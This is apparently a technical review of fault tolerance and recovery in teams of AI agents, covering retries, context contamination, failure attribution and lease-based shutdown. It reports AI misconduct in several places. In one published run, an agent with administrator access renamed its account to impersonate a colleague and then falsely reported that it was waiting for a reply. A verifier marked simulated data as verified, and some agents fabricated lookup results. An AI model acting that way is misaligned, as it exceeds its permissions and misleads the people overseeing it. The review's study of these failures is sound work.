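# Fault tolerance in teams of AI agents: partial restart, replay, circuit breakers, escalation and independent shutdown

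## How a team of agents fails, and what recovery has to do

Fault tolerance is a computing system's ability to keep delivering correct service when something inside it goes wrong. Engineers developed its main methods for telephone exchanges, databases and networks of servers. Developers now apply those methods to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that take actions on their own. Agents often work in teams, and one agent's mistake can pass through the others until one of them makes a wrong payment or sends a wrong message. Recovery means getting the team working correctly again, preferably without asking the agent that went wrong to retry with the same text as input.

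### Agents, harnesses and orchestrators

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send money on its own. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result comes back as text, and the model picks the next action. The software around the model is called the harness. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, counts the loop, tools, guardrails and context management as parts of the harness.

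Context is all the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The model retains nothing from earlier turns, so at every turn the harness has to resend the instructions, tool descriptions and record of past actions, along with anything new. A wrong number that enters the context at the third turn is therefore sent again at every later turn until something removes it.

An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the team's task and assigns the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a common arrangement, in which a lead agent plans the work and writes a brief for each of several subagents. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context, and return summaries of their findings. The lead agent and subagents share only these briefs and summaries, and either can leave out something important. Anthropic's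 early lead agents wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains, all without a crash or a tool error.

### An invoice for 4,900

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. An invoice for 4,900 arrives as a PDF. The orchestrator assigns it to a reader agent, which writes a summary with the supplier's name, due date and amount. The reader swaps two digits and writes 9,400. The orchestrator gives the summary to a checker agent, which compares the proposed payment with the summary, finds that they agree and approves the payment. The checker never opens the PDF. A payer agent instructs the bank to send 9,400.

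The case is invented, but the division of labour is realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate functions for capturing invoices, validating them and executing payments. The validation function compares the invoice data with purchase orders, contracts and business rules, while the checker in the example has no outside evidence of this kind.

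### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies how far users can justifiably trust a system, gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which people mix up in everyday speech. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, worded that way because identifying the cause takes judgment.

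In the invoice case, the fault may be a blurred scan or the model's weakness at copying digits, and the company may never learn which. The error is the figure 9,400 in the reader's summary, and the failure is the payment. The error is latent until somebody notices it.

Avižienis and colleagues also describe how errors spread from one component to the next. When the reader hands over its summary with the wrong figure, it has failed to supply correct data, and that failure reaches the checker as an external fault. The wrong figure becomes an error in the checker's own state, then passes to the payer when the checker gives its approval. The team as a whole has not failed until the bank receives the instruction, and before then a repair only requires repeating some work.

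An error does not always lead to a failure. Later work may overwrite it or never use it, and redundancy, a second way of doing or checking the same thing, may catch it. Redundancy protects only to the extent that it is independent of whatever produced the fault. The invoice team's checker seems to provide redundancy, but it has no independence from the reader because it reads only the reader's summary.

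Agents correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating desktop programs and websites. The agents resolved 725 of them (about 52%) without outside help. In one run, an agent meant to fill in a departure airport but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar. It recognised the problem at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. Recovery was less common on the purely web-based tasks (66 of 201 errors), but a different model ran those tasks, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap. These agents all worked alone, and many of their mistakes showed up in the next response from the screen or page, whereas an error like the 9,400 figure in a summary gives no such sign.

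An agent can fail even when it reaches its goal, if it does so by unacceptable means. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) specify a task as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the outcome the task should reach, *I* the conditions that must hold along the way, *A* the actions the agent has authority to take, and *B* its budget. Completion means that *G* holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action is in *A* and that the conditions in *I* hold wherever they apply. Safe termination, in which the agent abstains or passes the problem on in a way the specification permits, is also an acceptable ending.

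For the invoice, *G* could be that the supplier has received payment, and *I* that the amount paid equals the amount owed. The payment of 9,400 violates only *I*. It goes to the right supplier, from an agent with the authority to pay, and fits within any ordinary budget, so a control that checks permissions and spending limits lets it through. A run that stops and asks a clerk to open the PDF makes no payment that day, but it can still be a safe termination under this definition. Recovery may aim for safe termination when it cannot reach completion.

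Faults can start inside one agent or between several. *Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), lists problems with reasoning, tool use, memory and security as faults inside one agent. Faults between agents include badly specified tasks, poor overall planning, poor communication, and stopping too early or never. The invoice case has both kinds, because the reader misread a number and whoever set up the checker's task told it to compare the wrong things. The error also spread in a typical way. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, a false belief commonly formed in one agent's working state, went to another agent in a message, and then led to an action.

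### What changes when the worker is a language model

The older methods of recovery rest on assumptions about the worker, and Wang, Wen and colleagues name three places where agents strain them.

When an agent retries a request, its model writes the request again, and the new version may differ from the first in form or content. A conventional program can resend the same request, and programmers make this safe with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request so that the receiving service carries it out only once. If the harness derives an agent's key from the request, the key for the second version may not match the first. Suppose a bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it tries again. This time it writes "Invoice 118" instead of "inv. no. 118", the key changes, and the bank makes a second payment. Anthropic reports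 that the agents in its research system behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so the harness can't rely on the model to repeat its earlier wording.

Stored state can be undamaged and still wrong. A database can detect damage by comparing a stored item with its checksum, a short number computed from the contents. The summary with 9,400 in it would pass that test because its text is exactly as the reader wrote it, but whether it is correct depends on where the number came from and what it stands for. Summarising can also introduce errors that a checksum would miss, such as when an agent condenses its notes and "not checked" becomes "verified".

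An agent's actions affect services it does not control. The harness can restore the agent's own files and context to an earlier point, but this does not change a bank's records, and agent frameworks often keep no record of which outside changes the agent has already made. In one published run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account's old name.

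This third problem is the least new, since databases spread over several machines have long had it. It is also the only one for which the 95 runs provide no evidence, because they come from question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes, and none changed a shared or third-party system.

### What a retry can fix

Retrying is the remedy that takes the least effort, but whether it can work depends on the error. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, a design for organisations of agents, sorts errors into three kinds. A transient error passes by itself, as when a tool call times out on a busy server and the same call succeeds a minute later. A deterministic error returns whenever the agent takes the same route. If a payment agent lacks permission to use an account, every request will fail, so the agent should stop and ask someone who can grant it. A systemic error hits several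 groups of agents at once, or the system that controls them. If the bank changes the format of its interface, every payment agent in the company fails together, and Zhu's design then trips a circuit breaker for the whole organisation.

One retry can help identify a passing fault, because an error that recurs probably has another cause. Avižienis and colleagues give recurrence as the test. Retrying a payment is risky, however, because the first attempt may have gone through even if the reply was lost. A retry by the same agent can also repeat the error if the failed attempt is still in its context.

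Public problem reports give some evidence of how often a retry could work. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected discussions of problems from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of the 13,824 failures they could classify, 91.3% were permanent, meaning that they recurred until somebody fixed the cause. Another 8.0% came and went, and 0.75% were transient. The true share of transient faults is surely higher, since people seldom report a timeout that has already passed. The paper treats its figures as a stress test, not a failure rate in operation.

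When the same researchers injected faults in those proportions into the tool calls of working agents, the agents still finished more than 90% of runs, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. So the usual result was a finished run with a poor answer, which a harness that checks only for crashes and timeouts would count as a success.

The misread invoice could belong to any of the three kinds, depending on the cause. If the reader made a chance slip, a fresh reader will probably get 4,900. If the scan is blurred, a second reading may well go wrong in the same way. If every reader in the company runs on a model that has trouble with this supplier's layout, the error is systemic. Choosing the right response requires knowing the cause, but nothing prompts anyone to look for it until someone notices that the figure is wrong.

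### The mechanisms of recovery

Scoped restart replaces only the agents that a fault has reached, here the reader, the checker and perhaps the payer, and leaves the rest of the team running. The new agents can resume from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of chosen state. Replay rebuilds state from an event log, an append-only record of what the system did, and uses the recorded results instead of calling the model again. Neither restoring a checkpoint nor replay changes anything beyond the recovery boundary, which separates the state that a checkpoint restores from the state that it leaves alone. The payment is beyond that boundary, so it requires compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking the supplier to return 4,500.

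Other mechanisms limit the damage while the cause is still unknown. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing part once failures pass a threshold, and later tests whether to resume them. Escalation passes a problem and its evidence to a person or component that has more authority or information. Independent shutdown stops the team without its cooperation. One way is to withdraw the team's leases, which are permissions to act that expire unless renewed.

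Most of these ideas are decades old. Zhu's framework, published in August 2026 as an independent researcher's draft, combined five of them for teams of agents: scoped restart, replay, escalation, circuit breaking and independent shutdown. Two design choices connect the five. The work is stored in records outside the agents' contexts, and ordinary code, not an agent, decides which changes take effect. When an agent proposes a change, the code checks that the proposal has the right form, the agent's lease is still active, the agent has authority for that change, and the state of the task allows it. If all four checks pass, the code makes the change and logs it. Replay can later rebuild the task from that log. To stop the organisation, a person has the system stop issuing leases and revoke the active ones.

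The framework is a proposal that has had little testing so far. Zhu reports a prototype and small-sample tests, makes no broad claim about performance, and leaves comparisons with a strong single agent and with simpler kinds of team to a later paper. Zhu hypothesizes that replay and backed-up files shorten recovery. Zhu also states that the shutdown guarantee assumes every tool and credential that matters passes through the harness. If the payer could reach the bank with a password obtained outside the harness, it could keep paying after the system had revoked every lease.

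## Why trying again in the same context often fails

When an agent's action fails, most harnesses add the action and its error message to the context and have the model continue from there. A context is contaminated if it contains material that makes further errors more likely, such as failed attempts, false beliefs or hostile text from an outsider.

In the invoice case, suppose a clerk thinks 9,400 looks high and the orchestrator asks the reader agent to read the invoice again. The reader's context still contains its own earlier summary, which gives the figure as 9,400. This may make the reader more likely to answer 9,400 again, depending on the model and on what else the harness puts in the context.

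### A formula for repeated attempts

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models the problem with two success rates. A task consists of T tool calls in a row, and an attempt succeeds only if every call does. In a clean context, each call fails with probability ε0, so the first attempt succeeds with probability p0 = (1 − ε0)^T. A failed attempt contaminates the context, so each later call fails with a higher probability, ε1, and each later attempt succeeds with the lower probability p1 = (1 − ε1)^T.

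All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p0)(1 − p1)^(K−1), so the probability of at least one success is

P = p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)].

Yang applies this to a coding agent from the company Verdent. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives the agent's results on 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent solved 76.1% of them at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% chance, would have solved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap of 17.4 percentage points to contamination. With p0 = 0.761, the value of p1 that fits is 0.113:

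0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) = 0.812.

If each attempt takes eight tool calls, the error rate per call rises from 3.4% to 23.9%, about a sevenfold increase.

The close match is weak evidence because Yang fits one free parameter to one number, so the formula would have matched almost any other three-attempt result just as closely. A model without contamination also matches. If the agent has a 93.7% chance per attempt of solving each of 81.2% of the problems, and can never solve the rest, it will solve 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. The two models differ at other numbers of attempts. The contamination model predicts 78.8% after two attempts and about 92% after ten, while the model without contamination predicts 80.9% after two and never more than 81.2%. Verdent reports results only for one and three attempts, which both models fit.

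Yang's paper also includes data from two coding agents that started afresh each time, so failed attempts couldn't contaminate later ones. Over five attempts, USEagent's success rate rose from 33.2% to 49.5% and OpenHands' from 26.8% to 44.1%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have reached 86.7% and 79.0% respectively. Both shortfalls are about twice the size of Verdent's. Yang attributes them to differences in task difficulty, which is plausible, but the same cause could account for Verdent's whole shortfall. Fitting the contamination formula to USEagent's figures gives a p1 of about 6.8%, even though those runs had no contamination.

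It is also unclear whether Verdent's agent kept its failed attempts in context, as Yang assumes. Verdent compares the agent's "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" to developers' trials and rollbacks, but does not say what the agent could see of its earlier work.

Two of Yang's theorems need care for other reasons. In the first, Yang proves that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but assumes from the start that a failed attempt raises the error rate. The second gives the best number of steps per attempt for a fixed budget of B tool calls, but Yang derives it by minimising (1 − ε0)^T(1 − ε1)^(B/T), which is not the failure probability in the paper's own formula. With the rates fitted to Verdent and a budget of 24 calls, the theorem's optimum is about 14 steps per attempt, which gives a 63% chance of success under Yang's formula, while eight steps per attempt give 81%.

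### Experiments that change only the context

Benchmark totals cannot separate contamination from task difficulty. Experiments can, by holding the task fixed and changing what the model reads first.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment on long tasks that put varying shares of wrong answers into a model's history and measured its accuracy on later turns. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models were an exception in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

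But thinking does not protect models in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models that had a failed attempt at the same problem in their context. One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining numbers arithmetically to reach 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, so the researchers could count the edits separating one solution from another. The models' new solutions stayed noticeably closer to the failed attempt, even when it was explicitly labeled incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller models with publicly available weights, but frontier models also got worse.

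Contamination can also make errors harder to spot. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The models became more confident after seeing an answer in context, whether or not it was right. A harness that retries until the model sounds confident could therefore accept the original mistake.

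Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test closer to agents' ordinary work. Letta, a company that makes context-management software, had the small model GPT-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks, then had other models continue from where its failed runs ended. These models scored an average of 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Some of that drop may come from the choice of tasks, since Letta included only those that a weaker model had failed.

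Models taking over from a failed agent did best when they inherited only the files it had left behind. They did worse when they also got a summary of its actions, and worst with the full list of actions. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the original tasks but third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but ranked first at recovery. These models date from 2025, and they inherited another model's errors rather than their own.

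### How a failed call gets copied

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which part of a failure record does the damage. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. This makes it possible to compute how likely the model is to write any given tool call. Gumaan compares that likelihood before and after the harness records a failure and calls the difference the corrective gain:

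G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

Here a is the failed call, o is the error message, C is the context before the attempt, and π is the probability the model assigns. A positive G means the record has made the same call less likely, as the harness's designers intended.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and G was negative for all of them. In a simulated office with twelve tools, Gumaan also compared the probabilities of four candidate calls at each step: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Three of the models also tried to repair short programs, with real error messages from the Python interpreter, and showed the same pattern.

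To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the harness had recorded the call. The failed call stayed in the context, but nothing marked it as a failure. This still produced 83% of the effect, so most of it came from the call's wording. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. An error message that quoted the failed call made repetition somewhat more likely, and a second failure of the same call made it more likely still.

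Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks for up to six steps each, with six different harnesses.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one exactly | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both and added "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
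| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both and blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step, as Yang recommends, led to the most repetition because Gumaan used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The same context therefore always produces the same output. The deletion restored the context that had led to the failure, so the model made the same call again. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible in runs this short, because five identical failed calls contain only four repeats.

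Many deployed agents sample their tokens from the model's probabilities. If a model gives a wrong call a 60% probability and the right one 40%, greedy decoding picks the wrong one every time, while sampling picks the right one in two out of five fresh attempts on average. Gumaan did not test sampling. USEagent and OpenHands both improved over five fresh attempts, which shows that clean retries can help when attempts differ.

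Less repetition did not lead to more completed tasks. Blocking the exact call left success unchanged, and the description lowered it by two tasks out of 24, which could easily be chance. The paper's results do not support Gumaan's statement at one point that success rose with the description. In one run, the model made the same malformed call five steps in a row. When the harness blocked that call, the model repeated it almost unchanged, adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument. A model this small also has other problems, and 18% of its actions were prose where the harness expected a tool call.

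### Larger models and the wording of errors

Repeating a failed call is sometimes the right response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on three kinds of error, and scored them by the action each error calls for. After a temporary failure the agent should repeat the same call, after a correctable error it should change an argument, and after a refusal of access it should stop and tell the user.

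The larger models that Woo and colleagues tested often repeated failed calls too little. When the harness left a temporary error in the usual place, five of the six models in the first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Woo and colleagues also computed Gumaan's corrective gain for most of their models. It averaged about +0.5 units per token, so the failure record usually made a repeat less likely. The reverse effect that Gumaan found appeared in only about 12% of items.

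The main experiments varied how the error reached the model. In one version, the harness replaced the failed exchange with a note. In another, it kept the exchange and added the same note in a new user message. The note named the failed call, listed its arguments, quoted the error and gave one sentence of advice, for example that a retry should succeed.

For most models, it made little difference whether the harness replaced the failure record with a note or kept the record and added the note, but for two Llama models the difference was large. When the right action was to stop, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary failure record and no note, 2% when the note replaced the record, and 100% when the harness kept the record and added the note. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 cases after the record was deleted, even with the added instruction "Do not call any tool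 again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the original failed exchange. Without these two models, the average difference between replacing the record and adding to it nearly disappears.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in six real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action in 57.8% of cases when the harness kept the failed exchange and in 45.6% when it deleted it. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Under a stricter score, which rejects a response that adds other calls to the correct one, the figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 44.4% and 37.8%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

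Both forms did much better than the ordinary record. Keeping the exchange and adding the note raised correct actions by 34.4 points for each of these two models. But the note told the model what kind of action to take, so the gain mainly shows that models follow good advice.

In practice, the harness has to identify the type of error before it can give advice. Woo and colleagues built a version that does this from the error text and tested it on public benchmarks. On ToolMaze, which injects tool failures into tasks, it raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%.

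The rules gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors and gave none for most of the others. A harness that knew the exact kind of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the automatic version had no measurable effect. That benchmark scores the final state of a long task, which one better step may not change.

Advising an agent to retry also brings back the risk that it will pay an invoice twice. Woo and colleagues, who tested mostly harmless tools, recommend withholding this advice when the harness has no information on whether repeating the action is safe.

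### Asking the model to check its own work

A simpler approach is to tell the agent to look for its mistake. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested this by inserting wrong or distracting passages into models' reasoning. Telling the models to spot and correct mistakes changed their scores by −0.05 to +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, raising scores by 0.15 to 0.34 for the most harmful passages, but the models still reached at most about half their normal performance on those problems.

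*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length recovered from failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary instruction-following models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step work. The ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test that depends more on recognising patterns.

The agents that Duan and colleagues studied fixed about half of their own errors, and they could often see the mistake on the next screen. The invoice reader gets no such evidence from being asked to check again, but it would from a purchase order for 4,900.

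Whether a model corrects a mistake also depends on who appears to have made it. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared outside their own reasoning, such as in a user's message or a tool result. This is one reason to give a suspect result to a new agent as a document to examine, instead of leaving it in the original agent's reasoning.

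### What a fresh context should contain

A retry needs a different context from the one that failed, at least when the model decodes greedily, because the same context will then generally produce the same output. The most useful thing to add is outside evidence of the error, such as a test result or a conflicting document.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that makes both changes. Agents were given 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed to meet. Agents that carried on in the same context stopped improving earliest. Agents that started over with notes from past attempts finished more tasks than those that carried on. Agents that could return to an earlier checkpoint did best. The harness restored the files and context from that checkpoint and added a summary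 of lessons from the abandoned attempt, which could include ideas that had proved wrong and other strategies to try. The ranking was the same for GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

In Letta's test, by contrast, a summary made results worse than no summary. The contents of the summaries may explain the conflict. Letta's described what a weaker agent had done, while AgentRewind's recorded what the agent had learned from failed checks. The model may repeat actions it sees listed, whereas a list of disproved ideas gives it a reason to try something else. No experiment has compared the two kinds of summary directly.

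The evidence is less clear on whether to leave out the failed action's exact wording. Gumaan's results favour replacing the call with a description for models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Woo and colleagues found that models of 3 billion parameters or more did at least as well on average when the failed exchange stayed in context as when it was deleted. Model size most likely explains the difference, because the copying effect shrank with size within each family that Gumaan tested. However, Woo and colleagues did not test Gumaan's remedy. Even when their harness deleted the failed exchange, its note repeated the call's name and arguments. How larger models respond to a description without those words is still unknown.

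A reasonable default for a larger model is to keep the record, add outside evidence, and replace the record with a description if the same call keeps failing. The Llama results suggest that a new agent given only a note about a predecessor's failure may keep calling a tool that has already refused access, so the harness should withhold that tool instead of relying on the note.

Clearing the conversation may not help if the bad work survives elsewhere. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, chose four programming problems on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna often got stuck producing invalid tool calls. After three invalid responses in a row, their harness discarded the conversation but kept the agent's edited files. With this intervention, the agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without it, and cost 57% more. The edits may have been wrong,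 or the problems may have been too hard for this model. Repetition caused by greedy decoding cannot be the explanation, because the model sampled its tokens.

A full restart also throws away good work. On seven easier problems, Jain and Vedam estimated the effect of restarting from scratch after 16 model calls. Luna's estimated success rate rose slightly, from 82.9% to 85.1%, and the whole gain came from one failed run. The estimated rate for a DeepSeek model fell from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its correct solutions came after the sixteenth call.

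One compromise is to give the new agent the old work without making it part of the starting state. The system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) provides the previous agent's edits as an overlay that the new agent can switch on or off. The overlay is off by default. An attached note includes a warning that the edits may be wrong and an instruction to reproduce the original problem before applying them, so that the agent tests them against an untouched copy of the code.

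No published study appears to have repeated Gumaan's measurement or the delivery experiments of Woo and colleagues on a frontier model. The closest evidence is the smaller decline that *Contextual Drag* found in frontier models and the gains that Zhuang and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. Both results suggest that contamination still affects stronger models, but neither shows whether those models copy failed calls as small ones do.

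For the invoice, a fresh reader should receive the PDF, the purchase order and a note that an earlier reading did not match the order. It does not need the old summary or the figure 9,400. If the scan is blurred, the new reader may still misread it, and a sharper scan or a different model would help more than another prompt. Ordinary code can then compare the new amount with the purchase order before anything reaches the payer.

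## Finding where the fault entered and how far it spread

A fresh reader can correct the invoice only if someone knows that the amount went wrong in the first reader's summary. Even then, the checker's approval and the payer's instruction are still based on 9,400. Before the team can recover, someone has to find the last point at which its state was sound and identify which agents and files have used the bad state since.

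Crashes are fairly easy to locate because they leave an error message at or near the step that failed. A false belief is harder to locate because it is ordinary text, and nothing marks it as wrong. In an experiment by Kraishan, cited by Wang and colleagues, agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but wrong but plausible values in only 59%.

### How errors travelled through 95 failed runs

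Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields. The instance noted the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure, the step at which the failure became visible, and any evidence before then that contradicted the error.

The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 40 runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. In 10, an agent misread or dropped something in its input, as the invoice reader did. In 10, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task before the work began, so the team never received the real question.

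In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents didn't use it in 88% of those runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents usually responded to trouble by replanning or retrying, but no response removed all of the bad state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so it repeated the same loop in a different form.

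That zero was almost inevitable because the study covers only failed runs, and its main record for each run describes a fault whose effects lasted until the failure. If an agent fully removed its error, as the agents that Duan and colleagues studied often did, its run would usually have been left out of the sample. The zero therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fail to correct themselves, though the runs do show how errors persist after a response.

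The annotator also judged whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 35 runs, it would have been. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would follow the same instructions again. In the remaining four, the bad state was also in places that several agents shared, which restoring one agent's state would not correct.

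Even the 35 depend on knowing where the fault entered. The annotator listed the controls that could have both noticed the error and reached the affected state. Checkpoints qualified in one run, presumably because saving a state does not detect errors, while an independent judge reading the unused evidence qualified in 70. These are judgements about recorded runs, and the researchers did not rerun any with the control in place.

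Wang and colleagues have no figures for how often human annotators would agree with the model's records, but they compared its records of 88 runs with existing human labels. In 52 of those runs, the record and the label were within one step of each other. The runs took place in sandboxes, so they provide no evidence about faults that end in a real payment.

### Naming the responsible agent and step

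Automated failure attribution uses software, usually a language model, to find which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the problem and introduced Who&When, the benchmark those 88 runs come from. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems.

The goal is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. Each decisive error is labelled with the agent that made it and the step at which it occurred. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours on this labelling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated results in the original paper were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

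Newer methods do better by working out how information moved between steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces backward through the steps that supplied its information. A model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. This helps distinguish the agent that made a mistake from the agents that repeated it.

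*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered that they shared five films. The correct number was six. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the retrieval was sound and the error entered at step 16. The paper's method identifies the right agent in 72.3% of Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%.

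Faults are much harder to locate in long runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared its method with ten earlier ones under a common setup. On the 58 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team with an orchestrator and four specialist agents, the best method found the exact step 36.2% of the time. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, the best result was 23.6%. For the Who&When runs, Luo and colleagues also gave each method the correct answer to the task, which a team in real use would not have.

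Recovery can work from a rough estimate of where the fault entered if the harness goes back further than the predicted step. Deng and colleagues' method comes within three steps of the label in 71.7% of Who&When runs. Restarting at the third step before the predicted one would therefore begin at or before the labelled error at least that often, though it would repeat some sound work. Even a margin of five steps helps less on LongRCA, where the best method comes that close in only 36.2% of runs.

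The labels in the Who&When benchmark also have problems. Wang and colleagues searched its raw text and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, so a method that correctly identified the crash would be marked wrong.

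The decisive error can also come too late to serve as a recovery point. In 37 of the 88 runs with both kinds of label, Wang and colleagues placed the fault before the decisive step, by a median of three steps. In most of these runs, the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. A harness that restored the state just before the decisive step would also restore the wrong assumption.

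Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers injected one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 of these runs. But simply showing the same model the whole record and asking for the faulty step scored 69.7% on Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9% on Who&When, so the injected errors are evidently easier to find.

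One reason, reported in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), is that a simple classifier located 95% to 100% of the injected errors for two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro by looking only at the words of one step at a time. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Results on natural errors are the better guide for a team trying to recover from its own mistakes.

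Researchers have mostly not tested whether attribution improves recovery within a run, a limitation Luo and colleagues acknowledge for their method. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. This result supports using attribution to improve later runs. Within the current run, attribution is accurate enough to suggest where a person or a checking program should look, but not to be the only basis for choosing a recovery point.

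### Choosing a justified recovery point

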